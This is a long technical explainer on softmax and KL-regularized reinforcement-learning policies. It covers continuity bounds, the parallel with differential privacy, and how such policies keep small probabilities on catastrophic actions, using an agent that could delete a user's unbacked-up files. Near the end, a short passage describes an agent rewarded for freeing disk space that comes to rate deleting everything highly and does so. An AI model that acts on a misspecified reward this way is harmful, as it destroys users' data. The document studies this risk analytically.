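# Softmax and KL-regularized policies and the probability they leave on catastrophic actions

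## Softmax policies, KL penalties and actions that cannot be undone

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. In a softmax policy, an action's probability grows exponentially with its estimated value. A KL-regularized policy uses the same exponential but starts from the probabilities of an existing policy, with a penalty for moving away from them. Developers often train language models with this kind of penalty. Both kinds of policy change gradually as the value estimates change. They also tend to leave a little probability on every action, including actions that cause irreparable harm.

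### States, actions and values

The usual formal model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. It also has a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. A policy π gives, for each state s, a probability π(a|s) to each action a.

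The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total of discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy in question afterwards. It splits into the reward now and everything later:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and V(s′), the state value, is the expected total from there on.

Suppose an agent manages a user's files, which have no backup. At each step it can edit a file, ask the user a question, or delete everything. Editing earns a reward of 1 per step, and the other two actions earn nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that edits forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so editing has value 10. Asking delays editing by one step, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Deletion leaves nothing to edit and therefore no future reward, so its value is 0. The value gap Δ, which is the best action's value minus the given action's value, is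 1 for asking and 10 for deletion.

A greedy policy always takes an action with the highest estimated value, and here it always edits. Li, Yang and Zhang (2019) note in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* that greedy choice on the optimal values already solves the plain reward-maximizing problem, so that problem doesn't require randomness. But agents have only estimates of these values. The value error ε is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between an estimated and a true action value. If the file agent's estimate for asking rises from 9 to 10.1, the greedy policy switches from never asking to always asking.

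### The softmax rule

A softmax policy replaces the hard choice with a graded one:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature is τ > 0. For the file agent at τ = 1, the formula gives editing a probability of about 0.731, asking 0.269 and deletion 0.000033, or roughly one in 30,000. Raising τ to 10 makes the probabilities more even, at 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. Lowering it to 0.1 puts more than 99.99 percent of the probability on editing, and as τ approaches zero the policy approaches the greedy one.

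Textbooks introduced softmax partly as protection against bad actions. The older ε-greedy rule makes a greedy agent explore by having it pick uniformly from all its actions with a small probability ε, which here is an exploration rate and unrelated to value error. *Evaluative Feedback*, a chapter in the first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, objects that such an agent is as likely to explore the worst-looking action as the second best, which may be unsatisfactory "where the worst actions are very bad", and offers softmax as a remedy. An ε-greedy version of the file agent that explores one percent of the time deletes everything with probability 0.0033 per step, a hundred times the softmax figure at τ = 1. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, instead recommends softmax because it focuses the agent's exploration effort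 on telling the promising actions apart.

Sutton and Barto warn in their chapter that setting the temperature requires knowing the likely action values and the powers of e. The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in the file example while leaving τ at 1 increases the gap for deletion to 20 and lowers its probability from about three in 100,000 to about two in a billion, although the files and the danger are the same.

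### Where the formula comes from

The exponential looks like an arbitrary choice, but it is the exact solution to a simple optimization problem. The entropy of a policy in state s, H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Suppose the agent maximizes expected value plus an entropy bonus:

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) + τ H(π)

The softmax policy with temperature τ maximizes expected value plus τ times entropy. In the file example at τ = 1, the greedy policy has an expected value of 10 and zero entropy, for a total of 10. The softmax policy has an expected value of 9.731 and entropy of 0.583, for a total of 10.313.

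A KL penalty leads to a more general formula that contains this one. The KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the expected value, under π, of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), where π_ref is a reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π allows an action that π_ref rules out. The agent now maximizes

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

for some weight β > 0. The derivation that *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives for a reward on whole responses carries over with Q in place of the reward. One adds a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 and sets the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero:

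Q(s,a) − β (log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(a|s) gives a constant times π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β), and the constraint fixes the constant:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_b π_ref(b|s) · exp(Q(s,b)/β)

Setting a derivative to zero only finds a candidate maximizer. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows without calculus that π* is the unique maximizer by rewriting the objective, for any policy π, as β log Z(s) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*.

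Dymetman also spells out the link to softmax. If the reference policy is uniform over k actions, KL(π‖π_ref) equals log k − H(π), so penalizing the divergence is the same as rewarding the entropy, up to a constant. An entropy bonus is, in effect, a KL penalty toward choosing uniformly at random. A better reference changes the result a good deal. Suppose the file agent's reference policy edits with probability 0.6, asks with probability 0.399 and deletes with probability 0.001. At β = 1, the regularized policy edits with probability 0.80 and deletes with probability about 6 in 100 million, because the small reference probability multiplies the small exponential.

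When the bonus or penalty applies at every step, the Q in the exponent has to include later bonuses or penalties as well as later rewards. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, give the resulting "soft" Bellman equation, in which a state's value is τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ), a smoothed version of the maximum. For the KL case the state value is β log Z(s), and *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this to write the policy as π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/β), where the advantage A(s,a) is the action value minus the state value. An action is more likely than under the reference if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

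Several fields arrived at this formula separately. Dymetman traces it through control theory in the mid-2000s and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning around 2010, and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. They still use it, for example in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026), which bases a training method for language-model agents on it. In this method, the action can be a whole response or the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reference is the slightly outdated copy of the model that generated the training data.

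### Support, and why the exponential never reaches zero

The support of a policy in a given state is the set of actions to which it gives nonzero probability. A policy that gives every action some probability has full support. Softmax policies always do. The exponential of a finite number is positive, and rewards with an upper and lower limit, together with discounting, keep every action value finite. Relative to the best action, an action with value gap Δ has probability exp(−Δ/τ), which shrinks very fast as Δ grows but would need an infinite gap to vanish. (Computers do round. In standard double precision exp(x) becomes exactly zero once x falls below about −745, so the file agent at τ = 1 would need a gap of 745.)

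Because of the entropy bonus, no finite penalty can reduce the probability of deletion to zero. Suppose a policy never deletes, and we move a tiny probability x from editing to deletion. As x increases, expected value falls at a rate of 10 per unit of probability, while entropy rises at a rate of log(p/x), where p is the probability of editing. That logarithm grows without limit as x approaches zero. At x = one in a million it is about 13.5, so increasing x still improves the objective. The two rates are equal at x = 0.000033, the softmax probability of deletion. Forbidding deletion lowers the best achievable score by only about 0.000033.

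Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the slope of the bonus becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero, the optimal policy gives every action positive probability. Bonuses with a finite slope at zero can produce sparse policies, which give some actions zero probability.

A KL-regularized policy gives positive probability to exactly the same actions as the reference policy, because it multiplies each reference probability by a positive exponential. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) makes the same qualification for the multi-step problem, where the soft update turns into ordinary dynamic programming as β goes to zero, but only over the actions that the reference policy allows. A KL-regularized policy can therefore delete the files only if the reference policy gives that action positive probability.

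### Catastrophic and merely costly actions

An action is catastrophic if nothing the agent does later can undo its harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the word for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle as well as society-wide disasters. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which "cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later". If good behaviour afterwards can make up the loss, the action is not catastrophic, however large the loss. Deleting a file, for example, is not catastrophic if the user keeps a backup.

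Action values do not reflect this difference. Suppose the file agent has a fourth action, a botched edit with an immediate reward of −9 that leaves the files intact. Its value is −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as deletion, so the softmax formula gives the two actions the same probability. But the agent can still earn everything it could before the botched edit, whereas it earns nothing after the deletion. The values match partly because discounting turns a permanent loss into a finite number that a one-off penalty can equal.

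Most theory of learning by trial and error avoids the problem of mistakes that cannot be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that it usually does this by resetting the agent periodically to the starting state, or by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. A subtler approach is to judge the agent only against what was still possible after its own past mistakes. In their example, an agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that takes the second counts as a success by this standard, since all its later actions are equally good. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) makes a related point about bandits, problems in which an action affects only the immediate reward. The usual assumption that rewards are bounded makes every error in a bandit recoverable. The paper drops this assumption, so a single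 action can have infinite expected regret (the shortfall against the best choice).

When errors are recoverable, an agent can succeed if its average loss per step approaches zero, even if it keeps making mistakes forever. When errors cannot be undone, Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which is its chance of getting through the whole task without one.

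### The objection to softmax

In 2017, Lee and colleagues objected to full support because softmax policies put "non-negligible probability mass" on actions whose values are low enough to dismiss, and because this gets worse as the number of actions grows. They demonstrated the problem with a simulated point moving on a plane with four reward peaks, where the action is a velocity. When they increased the number of available velocities from 9 to 49, the softmax policy lost more performance than the sparse policy they proposed. They also proved that the performance loss from an entropy bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, while the loss from their own regularizer stays below a constant. The probability of bad actions also adds up for the file agent. If we replace its single delete command with a thousand different destructive commands, each of value 0, their combined probability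 at τ = 1 is 3.2 percent, although each one is still very unlikely.

Both research groups saw a use for randomness. Lee and colleagues wanted a vehicle to know several good routes in case an accident blocks one, and Li and colleagues used nearly the same example two years later. But both objected to randomness that extends to every action. Li and colleagues objected more sharply, writing that softmax gives probability even to "really terrible and dismissible" actions, which "may result in an unsafe policy".

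The word "unsafe" needs some caution here, because both papers analyse the damage as lost reward, which is a poor measure of catastrophe. At τ = 1, the file agent's softmax policy loses 0.269 in expected value per decision compared with always editing. Almost all of that loss comes from asking too often, while deletion accounts for only 0.00033, about an eighth of one percent. Someone who tuned the policy by its average reward would therefore hardly notice the one action that permanently ends the work.

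Softmax and KL-regularized policies are smooth, meaning that small errors in the estimated values change the action probabilities only slightly. But they also leave some probability, called residual probability, on catastrophic actions that they rate as bad. A designer can set this probability to exactly zero, which raises the question of which kinds of smoothness remain.

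## How softmax turns value errors into small policy changes

Suppose the user in the file example starts to reward questions, so that asking earns 1 per step, the same as editing. Both actions now have value 10, and a greedy agent may pick either. Raising the reward for asking from 0.999 to 1.001 switches the greedy agent from always editing to always asking.

### Why greedy policies jump at ties

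Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, follows the path from rewards to actions to find where the jump happens. The path from rewards to optimal action values is smooth. Take two reward functions that differ by at most ρ in any state and action, and let D be the largest difference between the optimal values that they lead to. An action's optimal value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best next action. Switching reward functions therefore changes it by at most ρ now and γD later, so D ≤ ρ + γD, which rearranges to

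D ≤ ρ / (1 − γ)

The optimal values are thus Lipschitz in the rewards. Their Lipschitz constant, the most they can change per unit of change in the rewards, is 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 it is 10, and the file agent reaches this limit. When the reward for asking rises from 1 to 1.001, an agent that asks forever collects 10.01 instead of 10.

The problem starts with the set of best actions, which Xu shows is only upper hemicontinuous: if an action stays best while the rewards approach some limit, it is still among the best at the limit. A small change in the rewards can therefore suddenly shrink the set, but it can't add an action that was far from the best. When editing and asking tie, both are in the set, and the slightest difference between their rewards removes one of them.

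Xu proves that every tie among finitely many actions causes such a jump. The proof adds a tiny amount η to the value of one tied action, then runs the Bellman equation backwards to find rewards for which the altered values are optimal. These rewards differ from the original ones by at most (1+γ)η, but they make that action the only optimal one. The jump remains even if the policy splits probability evenly among the tied actions. Xu measures the jump by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With m tied actions, the distance is (m−1)/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten.

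If the best action's value exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, value errors below Δ/2 don't change a greedy policy. Exact ties are probably rare among learned values, but an error can also change the chosen action when the gap is less than twice the error. Xu argues that near-ties are common in language models because a reasoning problem often has several valid solutions, and suggests that this explains abrupt changes in behaviour after small changes in training rewards. But the theorem is about exactly optimal policies, and language models sample from a softmax over possible next tokens, so a real model would show at most a steep change, not a discontinuity.

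### The softmax bound, step by step

A softmax policy has no such jumps, and we can work out how much it can change. Fix a state, and let Q and Q̂ be the true and estimated values there, with d(a) = Q̂(a) − Q(a). By the definition of the value error, every d(a) lies between −ε and ε. Now move gradually from one to the other, using the values Q + t·d, as t goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating the softmax formula gives the rate at which each probability changes:

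dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · (d(a) − d̄) / τ

Here d̄ is the average of d under the current policy. An action gains probability if its error is above this average and loses probability if it is below.

Total variation distance concerns sets of actions, so take any set E, and let p be its current probability. Adding up the rates over E gives

dp/dt = p(1−p) · (d_E − d_rest) / τ

where d_E is the policy's average error inside E and d_rest is its average error outside. The two averages differ by at most 2ε, and p(1−p) is never more than 1/4. So p changes at a rate of at most ε/(2τ). Since t runs from 0 to 1, the total change is no larger:

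total variation change ≤ ε / (2τ)

In the tied file example at τ = 1, suppose the agent overestimates the value of asking by 0.1 and underestimates the value of editing by 0.1. The probability of asking rises from 0.50 to 0.55, whereas under a greedy policy it would rise to 1.

The same steps work for a KL-regularized policy with a fixed reference policy, because the reference probabilities drop out when we differentiate. The penalty weight β takes the place of τ.

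To start from an error in the rewards, we also need the soft Bellman equation. Its smoothed maximum shares the property that the earlier argument used: if no input changes by more than some amount, neither does the output. Soft-optimal values are therefore also Lipschitz in the rewards with constant 1/(1−γ), and combining the two bounds gives Xu's result for entropy-regularized policies:

total variation change ≤ ρ / (2τ(1−γ))

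The bound depends heavily on the discount factor γ. At temperature τ = 1, a reward error of 0.01 moves the policy by at most 0.05 in any state when γ is 0.9, and by at most 0.5 when γ is 0.99. At 0.999 the bound is 5, which is useless because no two distributions are more than 1 apart. A higher temperature tightens the bound but reduces the reward somewhat.

### Nair's result and what it measures

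*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that the change in the probabilities is at most 1/(2τ) times the change in the values when the same ℓp norm measures both. This holds for every ℓp norm, from ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes, to ℓ∞, which takes the largest one. The result settles a disagreement about softmax's Lipschitz constant in these norms, which is 1/2 at τ = 1. Many papers took it to be 1, and at least one gave 1/4.

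Nair considers a slight increase in one action's value. That action gains probability at a rate of π(a)(1−π(a))/τ, and the others together lose probability at the same rate. The absolute rates add up to 2π(a)(1−π(a))/τ, which is at most 1/(2τ), and this proves the ℓ1 case. Raising one action's value changes a second action's probability at the same rate as raising the second's value changes the first's probability, so the ℓ∞ case follows. An interpolation inequality covers the norms in between.

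The constant cannot be improved. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, softmax reaches it whenever one action has a probability of exactly one half. For the norms in between, with more than two actions, softmax only gets arbitrarily close to it, as the probabilities of two actions approach one half and the rest approach zero. Nair also perturbed the inputs of softmax policies in two simulated control tasks. In CartPole, which has two actions, the measured constant was 1.9996 at τ = 0.25, just under the theoretical limit of 2. The agents had random initial weights, so their networks probably gave both actions similar values, which is where softmax is most sensitive.

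Nair's theorem and the total variation bound both contain the factor 1/(2τ), but they limit different things. Nair's ℓ∞ bound limits the change in any single action's probability to ε/(2τ). The total variation bound applies the same limit to the total probability of any set of actions, which is a stronger result when the set is large. Suppose an agent has a thousand equally good actions, and it overestimates half of them by a small ε and underestimates the rest by the same amount. Each action's probability changes by only about 0.001·ε/τ, but the overestimated half gains about ε/(2τ) in total. Summing Nair's ℓ∞ bound over that half gives a limit of 250·ε/τ, about five hundred times the actual gain. Nair's ℓ1 bound gives the same loose limit because it uses the sum of all thousand absolute errors.

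### Additive and multiplicative continuity

A bound on total variation is additive. It limits how much probability a small error can add or take away, so it is of little use for very unlikely actions. Suppose a policy gives a catastrophic action a probability of one in a billion, with τ = 1 and a value error of 0.1. The bound is then 0.05, which would allow that probability to rise to about five percent, fifty million times its starting value.

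A multiplicative guarantee limits the ratio between the old and new probabilities. It usually takes the form of a log-ratio bound, a bound on how much the logarithm of any action's probability can change. For softmax, this bound follows directly from the formula. A value error of ε multiplies the numerator exp(Q(a)/τ) by a factor between exp(−ε/τ) and exp(ε/τ). It does the same to every term in the denominator, and so to the denominator as a whole. In the worst case, one goes up while the other goes down, so

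|log π̂(a) − log π(a)| ≤ 2ε / τ

where π̂ is the policy that uses the estimated values. The one-in-a-billion action can now rise by a factor of e^0.2 at most, to 1.22 in a billion.

Softmax can come very close to this limit. In the original file example at τ = 1, the probability of deletion is 0.000033. If the agent underestimates the values of editing and asking by 1 each and overestimates the value of deletion by 1, that probability rises to 0.000245, which is 7.39 times as high and matches e² to three figures. For the same error, the additive bound allows a rise of 0.5.

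The multiplicative guarantee also weakens quickly as the error grows relative to the temperature. Raising a probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred takes a log-ratio of about 16, so a value error of 8τ is enough. Lowering the temperature to make a catastrophic action rarer therefore also makes its probability more sensitive to value errors.

Proofs about training also rely on multiplicative control. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) studies policy gradient, which improves a policy by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that helps most. It proves that the remaining loss shrinks exponentially under certain conditions, and the proof requires the log-ratio between the policy and a full-support reference to stay bounded throughout training. The paper also describes an earlier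 proof for finite sets of states and actions, in which the bound on the remaining loss contains one over the square of the smallest action probability. If that probability is one in a billion, the factor is 10^18, so the bound can become nearly useless well before any probability reaches zero.

Among rules with a log-ratio bound, softmax is close to the best possible. Suppose a rule's expected value must stay within ℓ of the best action's value, whatever the values are. With n actions, softmax meets this requirement at temperature ℓ/log n, which gives a log-ratio bound of 2ε·log(n)/ℓ. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) proves that no other rule that meets it can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. For ℓ = 0.1 and a value error of ε = 0.01, an action's probability can change by a factor of up to 1.25 with three actions and about 4 with a thousand.

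### Why a log-ratio bound fixes the support

A log-ratio bound has a strong consequence for actions with zero probability. Suppose a rule turns value estimates into policies, and some finite number K limits its log-ratios: for any two sets of estimates, the logarithm of each action's probability changes by at most K times the largest difference between them. (If one of the two probabilities is zero and the other is not, the log-ratio counts as infinite. Two zeros count as no change.) Now suppose the rule gives action a zero probability under the estimates Q. Any other estimates Q′ lie at some finite distance D from Q, so

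π_Q′(a) ≤ exp(KD) · π_Q(a) = exp(KD) · 0 = 0

The action therefore has zero probability under all estimates, and the support never depends on the estimates at all.

Requiring the bound only for small errors doesn't help. If it holds for errors up to 0.01, we can move from Q to Q′ in steps of at most 0.01, and the zero probability carries over at each step.

So a rule with this guarantee can never exclude an action for having a low estimated value. It must either always give the action some probability or exclude it permanently, even when the estimates rate it best. If every action might turn out to be best, and the agent should then be able to take it, the rule needs full support. A KL-regularized policy with a fixed reference can exclude actions permanently and still satisfy the guarantee, because the actions that the reference excludes stay at zero probability and the log-ratio bound of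 2ε/β holds for the rest.

Epasto and colleagues prove a related result, that no rule with this kind of continuity can always avoid actions whose value is more than a fixed amount below the best. Their theorem covers the whole family of distance measures called Rényi divergences, which includes the largest log-ratio and the KL divergence. Continuity in KL divergence is a weaker requirement, because it limits an average log-ratio instead of the largest. But the KL divergence can also be infinite when the supports differ, so the same argument applies.

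Additive continuity has no such consequence. Consider a rule for just two actions, editing and asking, that gives editing the probability

1/2 + (Q(edit) − Q(ask)) / (2w)

for some width w > 0, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. When editing leads by w or more, the agent never asks. A value error of ε changes the difference between the two values by at most 2ε, so the probability changes by at most ε/w, and the rule satisfies an additive guarantee. It fails the multiplicative one at the cut-off, where a tiny error can take the probability of asking from one in a million to zero.

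Rules of this type exist for any number of options. Epasto and colleagues construct one, and *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) proposes another for awarding research grants partly by chance. Existing grant lotteries give all mid-ranked proposals the same chance, so a proposal's chance jumps when it enters that group. In data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review score by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. Their rule removes the jumps and still rejects the weakest proposals with certainty.

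Giving up full support doesn't make a policy much smoother, however, if we measure smoothness by how much the policy changes in total variation for a given value error. Epasto and colleagues show that any rule whose expected value stays within ℓ of the best must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of log(n)/ℓ by this measure, and softmax already achieves that. The reason to choose a rule with exact zeros is therefore that it gives some actions no probability at all.

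### The parallel with differential privacy

Privacy researchers derived the same formula and the same two guarantees while working on a different problem. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results from a dataset without revealing much about any one person in it. The published result must be partly random, and changing one person's record must not change the probability of any result by more than a small amount.

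McSherry and Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) how such a guarantee can also keep people honest, since nobody can affect the outcome much by lying. Their method for choosing among a set of options is now called the exponential mechanism. *Faster Differentially Private Top-k Selection* (2024) gives it in the form

probability of option y ∝ exp(−η · loss(y) / (2S))

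where S, the sensitivity, is the most that changing one record can alter any option's loss. The number η sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. (Privacy researchers write it as ε, which here stands for value error.) The exponential mechanism is a softmax policy whose values are negative losses and whose temperature is 2S/η. If we put a value error of S into the log-ratio bound 2ε/τ, the result is η, which is exactly the privacy guarantee.

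The sensitivity is usually much easier to establish than a value error. If the loss is a count of people, changing one record in any dataset alters it by at most 1. For an agent that learned its values from experience, ε is often only an assumption, and the log-ratio bound is no more reliable than that assumption.

Standard differential privacy allows the same change in probability whether someone alters a record slightly or completely, so Goldberg and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee smoothness. A variant called metric differential privacy does, because the log-ratio it allows shrinks in proportion to the size of the change to the record. That makes it the closer match to the log-ratio bound for softmax.

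The difference between additive and multiplicative continuity appears in privacy research as the difference between approximate and pure privacy. *Differentially Private Learning of Exponential Distributions* (2025) uses the standard definitions. In approximate privacy, for any set of results and any two datasets that differ in one record, the probabilities P and P′ must satisfy

P ≤ exp(η) · P′ + δ

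Pure privacy is the case δ = 0. If a result is impossible for one dataset, pure privacy makes it impossible for every dataset that differs in one record. Changing one record at a time extends this to all datasets of that size, which is the same constant-support argument as before. When η = 0, the condition bounds the total variation distance by δ, which is the additive guarantee.

The extra term δ can allow a catastrophic outcome. A program that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the approximate definition. An additive bound of 0.05 on a policy has the same weakness, because it alone would permit a five percent chance of deleting the user's files.

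Pure privacy avoids this problem, but it gives every bad option a nonzero probability. *Private Learning and Sanitization* (2014) states that the exponential mechanism is purely private and that, at a sensitivity of 1, the probability that it picks an option worse than the best by Δ or more is at most the number of options times exp(−ηΔ/2). A bad pick in private learning means a less accurate model, but a bad pick by the file agent can mean losing the files.

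## How much probability is left, and how it adds up over time

Suppose a state offers k catastrophic actions, each with a value at least Δ below the best action's. Under a softmax policy, an action with value gap Δ has exp(−Δ/τ) times the probability of the best action. The best action's probability is at most 1, so adding up the k actions gives

probability of a catastrophic action ≤ k · exp(−Δ/τ)

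For the file agent at τ = 1, the bound on deletion is exp(−10), or 0.000045, against an exact figure of 0.000033.

Value errors of at most ε can shrink the estimated gap by up to 2ε. In the worst case, the bound becomes k · exp(−(Δ−2ε)/τ), which is larger by a factor of exp(2ε/τ), the same factor as in the log-ratio bound.

This calculation treats the action values as fixed, but they also depend on the temperature if the agent receives an entropy bonus or incurs a KL penalty at every step. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, show that the exponential rate still holds in this case. They measure the gap Δ in the problem without the bonus or penalty, and prove upper and lower bounds on the probability of any suboptimal action. Both bounds shrink like exp(−Δ/τ), apart from constants and a power of 1/τ,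 so the probability can't fall at a faster exponential rate.

Those extra factors can be large at moderate temperatures. Suppose the file agent earns the entropy bonus at every step, and keeps earning it after deletion by choosing evenly among the same three commands, which no longer do anything. At τ = 1, the soft Bellman equation then gives deletion a probability of 2.9 percent, nearly nine hundred times the earlier figure. If the bonus stops at deletion, the probability is about two in a million. At τ = 0.1, the exponential outweighs the extra factors in either case, and the probability is below one in 10^39 even with the continuing bonus.

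### Risk over many steps

If the values stay at 10, 9 and 0, the file agent deletes everything with the same probability p at each step until it does so. It gets through T steps with probability (1−p)^T, so

risk over T steps = 1 − (1−p)^T ≤ T·p

The bound on the right holds even if the steps aren't independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If p varies from step to step, the sum of the per-step probabilities replaces T·p.

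At τ = 1, the risk of deletion over 10,000 steps is about 28 percent, slightly below the bound of 33 percent. Over a million steps, deletion is nearly certain, and the chance of avoiding it is about four in 10^15. Halving the temperature to 0.5 roughly squares the probability per step, reducing it to 1.8 in a billion, so the risk over a million steps falls to about 0.2 percent.

A million steps is not many for software that runs in many copies, since a thousand copies reach it after a thousand steps each. But T only needs to include the steps at which a catastrophic action is available, and their number depends on how often the agent visits dangerous states.

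### What a risk target costs in smoothness

Now suppose a designer wants the risk over the agent's whole life to stay below δ. It is enough that T·k·exp(−Δ/τ) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the highest temperature that the bound allows:

τ ≤ Δ / ln(kT/δ)

Lowering the temperature raises the policy's sensitivity limit, the 1/(2τ) from the total variation bound. To meet the risk target this way, the designer has to accept a limit of at least

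ln(kT/δ) / (2Δ)

For a risk of one in a million over a million steps, the file agent has kT/δ = 10^12. The logarithm is 27.6, so the temperature must be at most 0.36. The sensitivity limit rises from 0.5 at τ = 1 to 1.38, which means that a value error of 0.1 could move the policy by 0.14 instead of 0.05. Other targets for the file agent work out as follows:

| Steps | Risk target | Highest temperature the bound allows | Sensitivity limit, 1/(2τ) |
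|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 0.36 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 0.29 | 1.73 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a billion | 0.21 | 2.42 |

The requirement grows only logarithmically as the horizon lengthens or the risk target tightens. Making the agent's life a thousand times longer, or the risk target a thousand times stricter, adds 6.9 to the logarithm.

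The number of catastrophic actions also enters through a logarithm, but that number can be enormous. If an action is a whole response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about e^1082 possible actions. Even if only one in a billion is catastrophic, the designer has to divide the gap by about 1,090 instead of 28. A KL penalty can help, because then the total probability that the reference policy gives to catastrophic responses matters, rather than how many there are.

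Making the agent more patient allows a higher temperature, but it doesn't lower the limit on how far reward errors can move the policy. For a permanent loss of 1 per step, the gap is 1/(1−γ), so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the gap from 10 to 100 and allows a temperature of 3.6 instead of 0.36. But the agent's values also become ten times as sensitive to errors in the rewards. If we substitute τ = Δ/ln(kT/δ) and Δ = 1/(1−γ) into the earlier limit for a reward error ρ, ρ/(2τ(1−γ)), the discount factor cancels and leaves ρ·ln(kT/δ)/2. With the one-in-a-million target, a reward error of 0.01 can move the policy by up to 0.14 at either discount factor.

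### When the gap is wrong

All of this depends on the gap being real and on the agent estimating it correctly. With value errors of up to ε, the temperature condition becomes

τ ≤ (Δ − 2ε) / ln(kT/δ)

If the file agent's estimates can be wrong by up to 1, the temperature limit falls from 0.36 to 0.29. A designer who ignores this error and stays at 0.36 may get a risk of about one in 4,000 over a million steps instead of one in a million. If the error can reach 5 (ε = 5), the estimates for editing and deletion can tie, and no temperature meets the target.

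If the agent wrongly rates a catastrophic action above the safe ones, lowering the temperature makes that action more likely. Suppose a programmer rewards the agent for freeing disk space, and it comes to rate deleting everything at 11. It then deletes everything on its first step with probability 0.37 at τ = 10, 0.67 at τ = 1 and 0.94 at τ = 0.36. If the rewards leave out some kind of harm, a harmful action may also have as high a value as a harmless one, and the agent will take it just as often.

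Lowering the temperature too early can cause bad estimates. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) studies bandits in which the agent uses softmax (also called Boltzmann exploration) and lowers the temperature as it learns. Even if the agent knows every action's average reward, 1/τ must grow at least as fast as ln(t)/Δ, where t counts the steps and Δ is the gap in average reward, or the agent takes the worse action too often. This has the same form as the condition for a risk target. But if 1/τ is above 2·ln(t) from the start, the agent's expected loss grows in proportion to time on at least one problem with two actions and rewards between 0 and 1. A few unlucky early rewards can make the better action look worse, and the agent may then never try it again. For gaps below 1/2, the minimum rate ln(t)/Δ exceeds 2·ln(t), so no single schedule of this kind suits every problem.

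*Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) finds a similar conflict for agents that learn action values across many states. Slower cooling makes the estimates converge faster, but the agent keeps taking inferior actions for longer. When the gap is small, the total loss can grow almost in proportion to time, even if the designer knows the gap. Both papers measure lost reward, so their agents can learn by taking bad actions, but an agent can't safely learn about a catastrophic action by taking it.

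### No time limit

Suppose deletion is available at every step and its probability never falls below some floor p > 0. The chance of avoiding deletion for T steps is then at most (1−p)^T, which goes to zero as T grows, so deletion is certain eventually. A softmax policy at a fixed temperature has such a floor if the action values are bounded. At τ = 0.36, the file agent would last about a trillion steps on average before deleting the files.

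The probability of staying safe forever is therefore a discontinuous function of the policy. If a policy deletes with probability x at each step and otherwise edits, the probability that it never deletes is 1 when x = 0 and 0 for every x above zero. Raising x from zero to one in a trillion makes eventual deletion certain, even though it changes the policy at each step by only one in a trillion in total variation.

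Over a finite horizon there is no jump. Suppose two policies differ in total variation by at most d in every state. We can simulate them side by side with shared random numbers, so that as long as their histories agree, they choose different actions with probability at most d at each step. Over T steps the histories separate with probability at most T·d, so

difference in risk over T steps ≤ T·d

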